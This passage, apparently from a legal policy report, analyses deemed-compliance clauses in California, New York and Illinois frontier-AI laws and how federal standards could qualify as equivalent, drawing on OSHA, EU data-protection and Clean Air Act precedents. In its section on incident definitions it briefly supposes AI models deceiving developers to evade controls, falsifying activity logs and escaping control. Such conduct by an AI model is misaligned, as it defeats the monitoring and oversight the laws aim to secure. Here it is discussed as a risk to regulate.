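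| Test | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting; aimed at catastrophic risk | Same as California | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting and audits; addresses catastrophic risk in equivalent ways |
| Decider | Office of Emergency Services, by regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by regulation | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general, on its website |
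| "May" or "must" | May | May | Must |
| Revocation | Office must revoke if the test is no longer met | Same as California | Agency must update its guidance; no express revocation |
| What the state still receives | Internal-use risk summaries, but not necessarily incident reports | Copies of federal incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, ownership statements and fees | Possibly nothing |

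Suppose in 2027 a federal agency required all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, using the states' definition, and California and New York both designated the rule. Illinois could not designate it, because the rule contains no audit requirement.

A developer that had made the declarations in California and New York would send its incident report to the federal agency and a copy to New York, and would not have to send California anything. It would also have to report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Without the yielding clauses, it would have had to write separate reports for all three states. Even with them, it would still have to meet California's and New York's other requirements, including publishing its framework.

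California and Illinois impose whistleblower protections, but the New York State Senate's published section list for New York's RAISE Act includes none. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* nevertheless lists them among the duties that all three states impose.

### No designations so far

Only California could have put a designation into effect by December 2026, because the New York and Illinois clauses do not start until January 2027. California does not appear to have done so. Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. As of May 2026, it listed no designated federal standard.

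The office has also had little to designate. Congress has not passed a reporting requirement for frontier AI incidents. The Trump administration spent the summer of 2026 working on a framework for testing the cyber abilities of the most capable models, but that alone cannot qualify in any of the three states because each requires a standard for incident reporting. New York and Illinois will probably also have little to designate at the start of 2027.

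California passed another AI safety law in 2026, SB 813, which appears to contain no clause that yields to a federal standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, goes through the provisions one by one and mentions no such clause. The closest provision lets a new state commission consult federal agencies when it writes standards for AI audits.

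Legislators changed the bill after June, so the signed law differs from the version the committee described. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, summarizes the signed law and does not mention a yielding clause either. The law sets up a voluntary system in which approved organizations assess AI systems. A deemed-compliance clause would have little effect there, because a developer can decline an assessment.

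### What developers asked for

OpenAI asked California for much wider deference than SB 53 provides. On August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) urged the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework, such as the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI (2025) repeated the request publicly the next day.

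The company had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates models for national security risks.

Lehane's best argument was that a state cannot carry out safety tests that depend on sensitive information and national security expertise. He argued that if California cares about safety, it should encourage developers to work with the agencies best able to do the testing. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them.

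The proposal had a serious weakness. A developer could sign the European code and then break it, and California would have to rely on European officials to notice and respond. A federal testing agreement might be thorough and still leave the public without the published framework and incident reports that SB 53 was meant to secure. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator.

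The enacted clause leaves out most of what OpenAI wanted. It does not recognize European rules or agreements between a developer and an agency, and it covers only one group of duties. Under the clause, a developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates state law. SB 53 took its final form soon after the letter arrived. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis attributes the provisions enacting the transparency act to Assembly amendments of September 5, 2025. The letter could therefore have influenced the idea of a federal route, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

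Both of OpenAI's routes later appeared in Illinois's SB 3444, a failed liability bill that the company at first supported. The clause Illinois enacted in SB 315 covers as much state law as OpenAI had asked for in California, but it still requires a designated federal standard that includes audits. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring.

State officials have mostly replied to calls for national uniformity by pointing out that Washington has not acted. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, used almost the same words about Washington. This is a good answer to a company that asks a state to wait for Congress, but a weaker one to OpenAI's 2025 letter, which asked California to recognize arrangements that already existed.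 The better reply to the letter is that those arrangements did not do what SB 53 does.

By July 2026, OpenAI was asking states to copy one another's laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for converging on safety frameworks, incident reporting and audits. He called this "reverse federalism", a way for states to build a national standard in practice. But he said states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts can do better.

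A month later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, linked the request to the company's security failures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

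If California made such conduct reportable under section 22757.13, a federal standard would also have to cover it, or come close enough to count as substantially equivalent, before the Office of Emergency Services could designate that standard under the yielding clause.

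## Deciding whether a federal standard is equivalent

Under all three state laws, a federal standard qualifies only if its incident-reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. None of the laws defines that phrase, and as of December 2026 no state agency or court appears to have applied it to a federal AI rule. The three agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the same federal standard qualifies, because their states' rules differ and because equivalence can mean several things.

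### Four readings of the phrase

An official comparing a federal standard with a state rule could look for any of these:

- the same text, so that the federal standard contains the same duties in much the same words;
- the same stringency, so that the federal duties demand at least as much of developers;
- the same results, so that officials and the public end up at least as well informed about dangerous incidents;
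- the same enforcement, so that federal officials catch and punish violations at least as reliably as the state would.

The wording of the statutes best supports comparing how strict the state and federal rules are. "Substantially" allows the wording to differ, and "stricter" makes sense only if officials compare how much each rule requires. The clauses also refer to the requirements that a federal document "imposes or states", which points to the document's text.

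The enforcement reading is the hardest to defend in California and New York. Both states accept federal guidance documents, which federal agencies generally can't enforce. If a standard qualified only when federal officials enforced it as well as the state would, guidance would rarely if ever qualify, and the legislatures would have had little reason to list it. Both states can also enforce the federal standard themselves, because a developer that chooses the federal route and breaks the standard violates state law.

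The results reading helps most in deciding how much difference "substantially" allows. Two reporting deadlines can differ by a day without anyone being worse off. If a difference would keep the state from learning of an incident, or from learning of it in time to respond, officials have a good reason to call it substantial.

### Three hard cases

A federal standard may be stricter than the state rule in one part and weaker in another. For example, a federal rule might require developers to report the theft of model weights within 24 hours but not require them to report a loss of control. An official who weighed the rule as a whole might let the short deadline make up for the missing category. The statutes don't forbid this, because they compare "standards or requirements" for incident reporting in general, not duty by duty. But it would be a poor way to apply them, since the state could get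 fast reports of thefts and still not learn that a model had escaped control. It would be better to let a stricter provision make up for a weaker one only when both serve the same purpose. A rule with a slightly longer deadline but more detailed reports might then pass.

Developers would not have to follow voluntary guidance from CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models. For the reason given above, that cannot disqualify the guidance in California or New York, but the guidance would need to be definite. A developer can fail to meet a recommendation to report incidents within 72 hours, but a recommendation to "consider timely disclosure" gives a court almost nothing to enforce. Guidance faces a further obstacle in Illinois, where the federal document must be one that "requires" independent audits. That word most naturally means a legal duty, although a developer could argue that guidance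 requires an audit of anyone who chooses to follow it.

The third hard case is a good rule with no staff to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows how this could happen. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill would require incident reports without giving officials subpoena power to investigate them, and would appropriate no money for the new office receiving them. The reporting rule could still match a state's on paper.

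A state attorney general could sue a developer that broke such a rule, but would first have to learn of the violation. California would depend on federal staff to notice a missing report. New York would receive copies of federal reports, but it could also miss an incident that a developer never reported.

How much these gaps matter depends on whether the state agency has a choice. California and New York officials could decline to designate an unenforced standard even if its text qualified. Illinois officials must designate a standard that meets their law's conditions, which do not mention federal staffing or budgets. They could refuse only by arguing that a rule nobody enforces does not address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act.

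### The Great American AI Act as a test

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, included a three-year preemption clause. If Congress had enacted the draft without that clause, the three state laws would have stayed in force, and their agencies would have had a federal reporting rule to assess for equivalence.

| | June 2026 draft | California | New York | Illinois |
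|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Theft of weights, loss of control | Reportable without any harm | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable after death or injury |
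| Model deceives its developer | Not listed | Reportable without any harm | Reportable without any harm | Reportable without any harm |
| Who must report | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Independent audits | Every six months | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Likely answer | | Probably equivalent | Probably not equivalent | Probably not equivalent |

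#### Deadlines

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents matches California's. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, a fifth of that time. The deadlines also start at different points. In New York, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

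According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place, but New York legislators negotiated a 72-hour deadline and an earlier trigger for reporting. A New York official would find it hard to call 15 days substantially equivalent to 72 hours after the legislature had rejected the longer deadline.

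The strongest argument on the other side is that the draft would often have produced an earlier report, because its definition of an incident does not require harm. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on March 1, and the developer discovers the theft that day. On April 20, someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures several people, and the developer learns of it immediately. Under the draft, the developer would have to report by March 16. Its report would be due by April 23 in New York and Illinois and by May 5 in California, because those states require developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

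The draft would allow later reporting than the state laws when harm comes immediately. If a developer loses control of a model on March 1, a person dies, and the developer shuts the model down the same day, it must notify New York and Illinois by March 4. The draft would give it until March 16, because the 24-hour rule applies only while there is an imminent risk to life. Overall, officials would learn sooner under the draft about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but later about harm that has already happened.

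#### Which incidents count

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights; loss of control of a model; and failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. None of them requires death, injury or property damage, so the definition is in most cases much broader than the states' definitions.

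However, the draft omits a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, the one kind of incident that the states made reportable even without harm. The size of this gap depends on what "failure" means. If a model falsified its activity logs for a week before anyone noticed, the developer's monitoring would clearly have failed, and the draft would require a report. If the monitoring caught the model on its first attempt, the developer could say that its measures had worked and there was nothing to report. The states would still require a report if the attempt showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Such attempts are an early warning of the kind of model that the state laws were meant to guard against, so California would have a serious reason to hesitate before finding the draft equivalent.

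The draft also does not list harm from a catastrophic risk as a separate incident. Such harm would usually involve a failure of safeguards, but a developer might have had no safeguard against a particular misuse. If its model then helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed a hundred people, the developer could argue that no mitigation measure had failed. Most officials would sensibly reject that argument because having no safeguard is the worst kind of failure. Still, California would want the point settled before it gave up its own rule.

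#### Small developers

The draft would cover only frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding year. A startup that trained a frontier model with investors' money could have no federal duty to report, even though all three states would require it to.

An agency can still designate a federal rule that doesn't cover some startups, because those startups would remain under the state rule. However, one of them might declare its intent to use the federal route and then claim to comply with a federal law that imposes no requirements on it. The state could reply that a developer must meet the federal standard whether or not federal law binds it. The agency could avoid this dispute by limiting its designation to developers that the federal law covers.

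#### Audits

The draft would meet Illinois's audit condition more easily than any other. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check compliance with the draft's transparency and reporting rules and assess whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risk. Illinois's annual audit includes an assessment of internal controls but does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate.

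Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the federal system would be much stronger in practice. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that because developers choose and pay their auditors, auditors in Illinois will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. Under the draft, federal officials could set minimum standards for audits and revoke an auditor's license.

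The federal audit also has two weaknesses. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an earlier commentary on the draft, warns that such assessments tend to become box-ticking unless the standard has a firm minimum. Bullock also observes that a developer who hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on what the auditor found. But Illinois does not require developers to adopt an auditor's recommendations either, and it sets no minimum level of safety for the auditor to apply.

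Publication could be a harder problem. Illinois developers must publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that auditors would report to CAISI and that state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, but it does not mention a public version. If the reports went only to officials, Illinois could reasonably find that the federal audit requirements were stricter on developers but gave the public less information.

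#### The likely answers

California could probably designate the draft. The deadlines match, the federal definition covers far more incidents, and the draft is plainly aimed at catastrophic risk, as SB 53 also requires. Whether the draft adequately covers deception is arguable. The Office of Emergency Services might try to designate the draft for every other kind of incident and keep requiring deception reports itself, but SB 53 does not expressly allow a partial designation. The office could also use its discretion to wait until a federal regulation covered deception.

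New York would probably refuse to treat the draft as equivalent, because of the deadline. A developer could reasonably argue that the draft's reporting rules are stricter overall, as the example of the stolen weights suggests, but New York's office would not have to accept that argument.

Illinois would probably refuse too, even though the draft would satisfy its audit condition. That refusal would be easier to challenge, because the agency must designate a standard that qualifies. A developer could make the argument about early reports in court. The agency's best reply would be that "equivalent" should be read strictly when approval might excuse a developer from the entire act, including requirements missing from the draft, such as ownership filings.

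Small differences in a federal text could change these answers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July successor to the draft, would require reports within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. It lists deception and harm from a catastrophic risk as incidents, and sets no revenue minimum for reporting. If it had no preemption clause, both California and New York could probably designate it.

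Equivalence would be less certain in Illinois. The July bill's annual audit would cover compliance with the developer's own safety framework, while the Illinois clause calls for audits of incident reporting as well. The bill's definition of a large developer also depends partly on spending. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI development spending over three years would have to undergo an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. The July bill is closer to state law than the earlier text on reporting, but further from it on audits.

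### How other regimes judge equivalence

Officials in other fields have compared one government's rules with another's for decades. Two examples show how much the result depends on whether they also compare enforcement.

#### Workplace safety

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state may run its own workplace-safety program in place of the federal one if the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves its plan. This reverses the comparison in a yielding clause, because the state must meet the federal standard. California and about twenty other states run plans that cover private employers.

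The statute requires both a state's standards and their enforcement to be at least as effective as the federal ones in providing safe workplaces. It separately requires assurances of qualified staff and adequate funds. Congress wrote these requirements into the workplace test explicitly, while the state AI clauses omit them, which is another reason to doubt that "substantially equivalent" implicitly includes them.

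Comparing written standards has been the easiest part, but disputes can still take years. When OSHA issues a new standard, states normally have six months to adopt one at least as effective. In 2012 Arizona passed a law that generally required conventional fall protection for home builders only at heights of 15 feet or more, while the federal rule began at six feet. OSHA did not formally reject the Arizona standard until February 2015, so builders there could work under the weaker rule for nearly three years. Arizona's legislature had already voted to repeal its rule if OSHA rejected it, so the state returned to the federal standard without another vote.

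Enforcement has been harder to compare. In *AFL-CIO v. Marshall* (1978), unions objected that the Labor Department was approving state plans whose staffing merely matched what the federal government would have provided. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that this was not enough in the long run, because Congress had wanted enough inspectors for fully effective enforcement. For the same reason, a favorable comparison with a state office that had hardly any staff would prove little about a federal AI office's enforcement.

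Comparing programs by their results has been harder still. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2011 that OSHA had not determined whether state programs were at least as effective as its own, and criticized it for measuring activity, such as inspections, rather than safety. AI standards would be even more difficult to judge by results. Catastrophic AI incidents, unlike workplace injuries, are so rare that a state could wait many years without learning which of two reporting rules worked better.

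#### Data protection

European Union law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the bloc. Companies can transfer data freely to a country if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has found in an *adequacy decision* that the country protects personal data adequately. The Commission has made three such decisions for the United States, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of them.

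Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the first challenge after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The Commission's 2000 decision, known as Safe Harbor, allowed transfers to American companies that promised to follow privacy principles. In October 2015 the court ruled that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent". A foreign country could use different means from the EU's, but they had to be effective in practice. The Commission had not established that American law limited the government's access to the data, and national security requirements overrode the companies' promises.

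The Commission replaced Safe Harbor with a decision called Privacy Shield in 2016. The court struck it down in July 2020, because American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints. A third arrangement followed in 2023, after the United States added new limits on surveillance and a review court. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who challenged it appealed.

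American states should examine the standard itself and any other laws that could override it. The Safe Harbor principles looked reasonable in isolation, but other laws overrode them. A federal reporting rule for AI could have the same weakness if a separate law let an agency exempt a developer or forbade reports about models used in classified work.

The court also gave no grace period in 2020, so thousands of companies that had relied on Privacy Shield immediately had to find another legal basis for their transfers. Developers using a federal route in California or New York would be wise to keep a process ready for state reporting, in case a designation ends just as suddenly.

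The analogy has limits. The European court was protecting a fundamental right to privacy, which led it to demand effective remedies and review the Commission closely. State courts would be interpreting an ordinary statute, and would probably defer more to a state agency's judgment.

### Who may hold the power

Even if a federal standard is plainly equivalent, a state constitution may limit the legislature's power to rely on it. State constitutions assign lawmaking to the legislature, and courts infer that the legislature may not hand that power to others. Under this *nondelegation doctrine*, a legislature can still let an agency work out details if it settles the main policy and gives the agency enough guidance. Handing power to another government is more troubling because the state's voters and courts have little control over what that government does.

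#### Static and dynamic incorporation

A state can adopt another government's law in two ways. *Static incorporation* adopts the law as it stands on a particular date. *Dynamic incorporation* adopts the law along with any later changes.

Suppose a state law requires developers to report incidents on the schedule in a federal regulation, which sets a 72-hour deadline. If the federal agency later extends the deadline to 30 days, a static reference keeps the state's deadline at 72 hours. A dynamic reference changes it to 30 days without a vote in the state legislature.

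State courts routinely accept laws that adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules (static incorporation) and have often rejected laws that also adopt its future rules (dynamic incorporation). The California Supreme Court set out this traditional distinction in *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), explaining that adopting future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation. In *Wallace v. Commissioner of Taxation* (1971), Minnesota's highest court applied similar reasoning to future changes in the federal tax code. When a reference is ambiguous, courts often read it as static to avoid striking down the law.

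New York has been especially strict about tying state law to federal rules. During the New Deal, its legislature made federal codes of fair competition enforceable as state law once they were filed with the state. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), the state's highest court held that this was an unconstitutional delegation. New York's constitution also forbids a statute to make an "existing law" apply without including its text, though courts have mostly read this as a way to keep legislators from being misled about what they are voting for. Voters amended the constitution to let the state income tax follow federal definitions as they changed.

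The federal Constitution is more permissive. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that applies each state's current criminal law on federal land within that state, including crimes the state created after Congress passed the statute. The Court reasoned that Congress itself had made a continuing choice to conform to local law. A state court could adopt the same reasoning but does not have to, because each state's highest court interprets that state's constitution.

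#### Dorf and Rossi on dynamic incorporation

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, sees dynamic incorporation as a real loss of self-government that can still be worthwhile. His *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008) discusses how it can save lawmakers effort and keep two jurisdictions' rules in step. But it also subjects people to changes made by officials they did not elect. The loss is less serious because the legislature can repeal its reference, but repeal takes a new majority, and changes made elsewhere take effect if the legislature does nothing.

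Jim Rossi, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law* (2016) that a blanket ban on adopting future federal law, enforced in advance, fits poorly with the principles state courts invoke for it, such as accountability. He would rather let legislatures adopt federal law as it changes and have state agencies and courts check afterward how officials apply it.

The two arguments are compatible. Dorf's concern is weakest where state officials can easily reject a federal change, and Rossi's solution depends on their ability to do so. California and New York give that job to their agencies, which must revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. Until an agency completes the revocation, complying with a weakened federal standard could still satisfy state law.

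#### Contingent legislation

A legislature can also make its law depend on a future event, which lawyers call *contingent legislation*. The Supreme Court approved this in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Congress had provided for trade restrictions to return if Britain or France, but not both, stopped violating American neutral commerce, and had left the president to proclaim whether that had happened. The court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally.

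A contingent law differs from dynamic incorporation because the legislature has already written the rules, and the other party's action determines only when they apply. A self-repeal clause is a contingent law because state legislators decide that their law should end, and Congress triggers the repeal by passing a statute. Such a clause is fairly safe from a delegation challenge, though a vague trigger can cause other problems, as the undefined "overlapping requirements" in Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have done.

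Deemed compliance lies between the two. A Michigan law protected drug manufacturers from most product liability claims if the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug. Patients argued that this gave a federal agency the power to decide who could sue in Michigan. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the agency approves drugs for its own purposes and that the legislature had merely attached a consequence to the agency's decision. Defenders of the AI clauses could make the same argument about a reporting rule that Congress wrote to serve federal needs.

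#### The most exposed clauses

Illinois's SB 3444 would have been the most vulnerable. It tied its liability shield to European AI requirements without fixing a date, so the shield would have become easier to obtain if European regulators had weakened those requirements. The bill's other route to the shield, an agreement with a federal agency, would have been hard to defend under the Michigan reasoning, because the company seeking the shield would have helped negotiate the agreement.

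California's exception for federal contracts has a similar weakness, because the developer helps write the contract terms that suspend its duties under state law. Federal law might override those duties in many of these cases anyway.

Of the deemed-compliance clauses enacted so far, Illinois's is the most vulnerable to a delegation challenge. It potentially covers the whole act, and the agency designates standards by posting them on a website, with no express power to revoke a designation. The four conditions that the General Assembly wrote into the clause should help. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court asked whether a statute sufficiently identified whom an agency could regulate, what harm it should prevent and what means it could use. The act does reasonably well on all three. Problems would arise if a designated federal standard changed and the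 agency left it on the list.

California's and New York's clauses are the safest. Each legislature has set the policy of accepting federal reporting rules as strict as its own, and a state agency must find that a particular rule meets that test. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court upheld a proposed city ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles. The court stressed that the city had settled the basic policy and that Los Angeles, as an employer, had its own reasons not to pay too much. The federal government may have no comparable reason to keep its AI rules strict, so California's duty to revoke its acceptance of a weakened standard must be the safeguard.

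An agency can reduce the remaining risk by designating a dated version of the federal standard and reviewing each amendment before accepting it. This is legally safer but less convenient, because developers would have to follow the old version or return to the state rule until the review was finished. The agency should also publish its reasons, comparing the two rules incident by incident, so that a court can see that a state official made the decision.

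A developer facing a penalty is the most likely challenger, since developers that benefit from the federal route have no reason to attack it. Suppose a company elected to follow a designated guidance document, missed one of its deadlines, and was sued by California's attorney general. The company could argue that the state was punishing it under a rule no legislature had passed. The state would answer that the company had chosen to follow the document and that the statute prescribed the consequence. Winning would help the company little in the future, because SB 53's severability clause would probably preserve the rest of the law, and the company would have to report its next incident to California within 15 days.

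## Federal floors and ceilings in the Clean Air Act

A deemed-compliance clause matters mainly where Congress leaves state law standing. How much of a state's frontier AI law survives will depend on whether Congress makes the federal standard a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, uses both designs. Congress enacted the first version of each in a 1967 statute that let states set stricter rules than the federal government for factories and power plants, but left the rules for new vehicles largely to the federal government.

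### What the act lets states do

Under Section 116, a savings clause, nothing in the act "shall preclude or deny the right of any State" to limit air pollution, apart from listed exceptions for vehicles, fuels and aircraft. However, a state may not "adopt or enforce any emission standard or limitation which is less stringent" than those already in effect under the national limits for new plants, the national limits for hazardous pollutants, or the state's plan for meeting federal air quality standards.

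Suppose a national limit allows a new furnace to emit 100 pounds of soot a day. A state may set its own limit at 60 pounds but not at 150. An owner who meets the 60-pound limit also meets the federal one.

Section 209(a) forbids states to "adopt or attempt to enforce any standard" for emissions from new vehicles. The ban covers state rules both stricter and weaker than the federal standard. Only California can obtain a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce its own standards.

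States keep control over the "use, operation, or movement" of vehicles already on the road. A city could close its center to cars on smoggy days, but it could not require carmakers to sell cleaner ones there.

Under section 211, once the EPA has regulated an ingredient or property of a fuel, a state that wants to control the same thing to reduce vehicle emissions must adopt an identical rule, according to the U.S. Code's *Regulation of fuels*. California is again exempt, and other states can have a different rule if the EPA finds that they need it to meet a national air quality standard.

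In 2005 Congress also capped the number of these special fuels. The EPA may not approve a new one if that would raise the total above its level on September 1, 2004. The cap limits how many kinds of fuel refiners must make, regardless of how strict each one is.

| Subject | May a state be stricter? | May a state be weaker? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and power plants (section 116) | Yes | No, once one of the listed limits applies | None |
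| New vehicles (section 209(a)) | No | No | California, with a waiver |
| New locomotives, and new farm and construction engines under 175 horsepower (section 209(e)) | No | No | None |
| Fuels that the EPA has regulated (section 211) | No; the rule must be identical | No; the rule must be identical | California, and a capped number of fuels in state plans |
| Aircraft (section 233) | No; the rule must be identical | No; the rule must be identical | None |

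Section 211 also lets the EPA block state rules without making one of its own. If the agency publishes a finding that a fuel ingredient needs no control, most states may not control that ingredient to reduce vehicle emissions. *Null Preemption* (2010) points out that floors and ceilings both presuppose some federal level of regulation. A finding of no need sets no such level and works like a federal moratorium. If Congress gave an agency this power over frontier AI, a finding of no need would leave states with no federal standard to designate.

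### Why Congress treated plants and cars differently

Because a power plant stays in one state, that state's residents bear most of the cost of strict rules and get most of the cleaner air, so the state can weigh one against the other. In *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation* (2007), the law professors Glicksman and Levy argue that the usual danger is too little regulation. Smoke drifts into neighboring states, whose residents have no vote on the plant. States may also relax their rules to attract industry, and a House committee warned in 1977 that this could become a "bidding war". A federal floor addresses both problems, and neither gives Congress a reason to stop a state from being stricter.

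Carmakers design a car once and sell it in every state. A Senate committee feared in 1965 that varying state standards "could result in chaos insofar as manufacturers, dealers, and users are concerned". Two years later a House committee considered whether carmakers could build every car to the strictest standard, but objected that this would raise prices nationwide, "with benefit only to those in one section of the country".

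The committee overstated its objection. A cleaner car emits less wherever people drive it, so buyers in other states would have received some benefit for their money. The objection holds only where the reduction in emissions was worth less than it cost, as it might have been in places without California's smog.

Glicksman and Levy draw a general test from this history. Pollution that crosses borders, states' lack of resources, and competition to attract industry support a federal floor because they lead states to regulate too little. A need for uniform products can support a ceiling, as can states' efforts to push unwanted facilities, such as radioactive waste dumps, onto their neighbors. Glicksman and Levy would not let courts infer a ceiling merely because stricter state rules cost businesses money, since almost every rule does that.

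### The argument for a floor

William Buzbee, a law professor, gave the best-known argument for preferring floors. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, rejects the idea that floors and ceilings are two versions of the same choice. He would rather call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", because it prevents anyone else from making a different one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Federal officials sometimes set poor standards, because they lack information or give too much weight to the industry's wishes.
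2. Even a good standard can become outdated, and Congress and federal agencies are slow to revise their rules.
3. Under a ceiling, states and their courts cannot make up for a standard that is too weak.
4. Under a floor they can, and their experience gives federal officials evidence for improving the standard.
5. Congress should therefore normally prefer a floor.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, especially for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The fourth is more doubtful because it assumes that states mostly correct mistakes. A federal floor does not help when the federal standard is too strict, because no state may go below it.

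States can also make mistakes of their own. *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, gives the example of a California fire-safety requirement that led manufacturers to add flame retardants to products sold in every state, including those that did not require them. In *Preemption Choice in Context*, Greve (2009) argues that the contributors to a book of essays edited by Buzbee barely considered that state officials might have bad incentives, or that as many as fifty-one regulators of the same product might produce too much regulation.

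The argument for a floor is therefore strongest where too little protection is a worse mistake than too much. Catastrophic risk is plausibly such a case, because a state can repeal an unnecessary rule but cannot undo a disaster. The claim about learning is harder to apply to AI because catastrophic incidents are rare. States could still learn quickly whether developers file useful reports and whether a definition leaves out important events.

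### The argument for a ceiling

Two other law professors, Issacharoff and Sharkey (2006), in *Backdoor Federalization*, defend uniform rules for national markets. They return to Justice Louis Brandeis's famous 1932 description of the states as laboratories of democracy. Brandeis wrote that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country", a condition that people who repeat the phrase tend to leave out. The case for a ceiling on product rules can be set out in five steps:

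1. A manufacturer makes one product for the whole country, and separate versions for different states would cost much more.
2. If state rules differ, the manufacturer must either pay for separate versions or build everything to the strictest rule.
3. Either way, people in other states bear the costs of a law made by legislators they cannot vote out.
4. Congress is accountable to voters in every state.
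5. Congress should therefore set a single rule that states may not change.

In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI and cites the New York and California bills. He argues that the Constitution itself forbids state laws that fragment a subject needing a uniform rule. On his view, courts could strike down such laws even if Congress never acted, which goes much further than a federal ceiling.

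The argument for a federal ceiling depends on the premise that making separate versions of a product for different states is expensive. If separate versions cost little, each state can have its own rule without imposing it on anyone else. Many defenders of floors also accept that high costs can justify a ceiling. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two*, written in defense of concurrent state and federal law, grants that preemption is justified in rare cases, such as when physical requirements clash or differing rules destroy economies of scale.

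The last step needs more support. Even if uniformity would save a lot of money, Congress might choose a bad uniform rule and leave it in place for decades. A ceiling is worth having only if the savings outweigh that risk.

### Which analogy fits a frontier model

A frontier model is like a car model in that a company develops it once, at great expense, and offers it everywhere. If Ohio required developers to leave virology papers out of their training data, they would have to train a second model for Ohio, stop offering the first one there, or give everyone in the country a model that knew less about viruses. In 1967, the House committee objected to the equivalent of this last option for cars.

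Software, however, is easier to vary by state than cars are. A developer could apply a stricter filter to the answers it gives users in Ohio for far less than a second assembly line would cost. Some users would get around the filter by disguising their location. It would also fail for a model whose weights the developer had published, because people could run their own copies without it.

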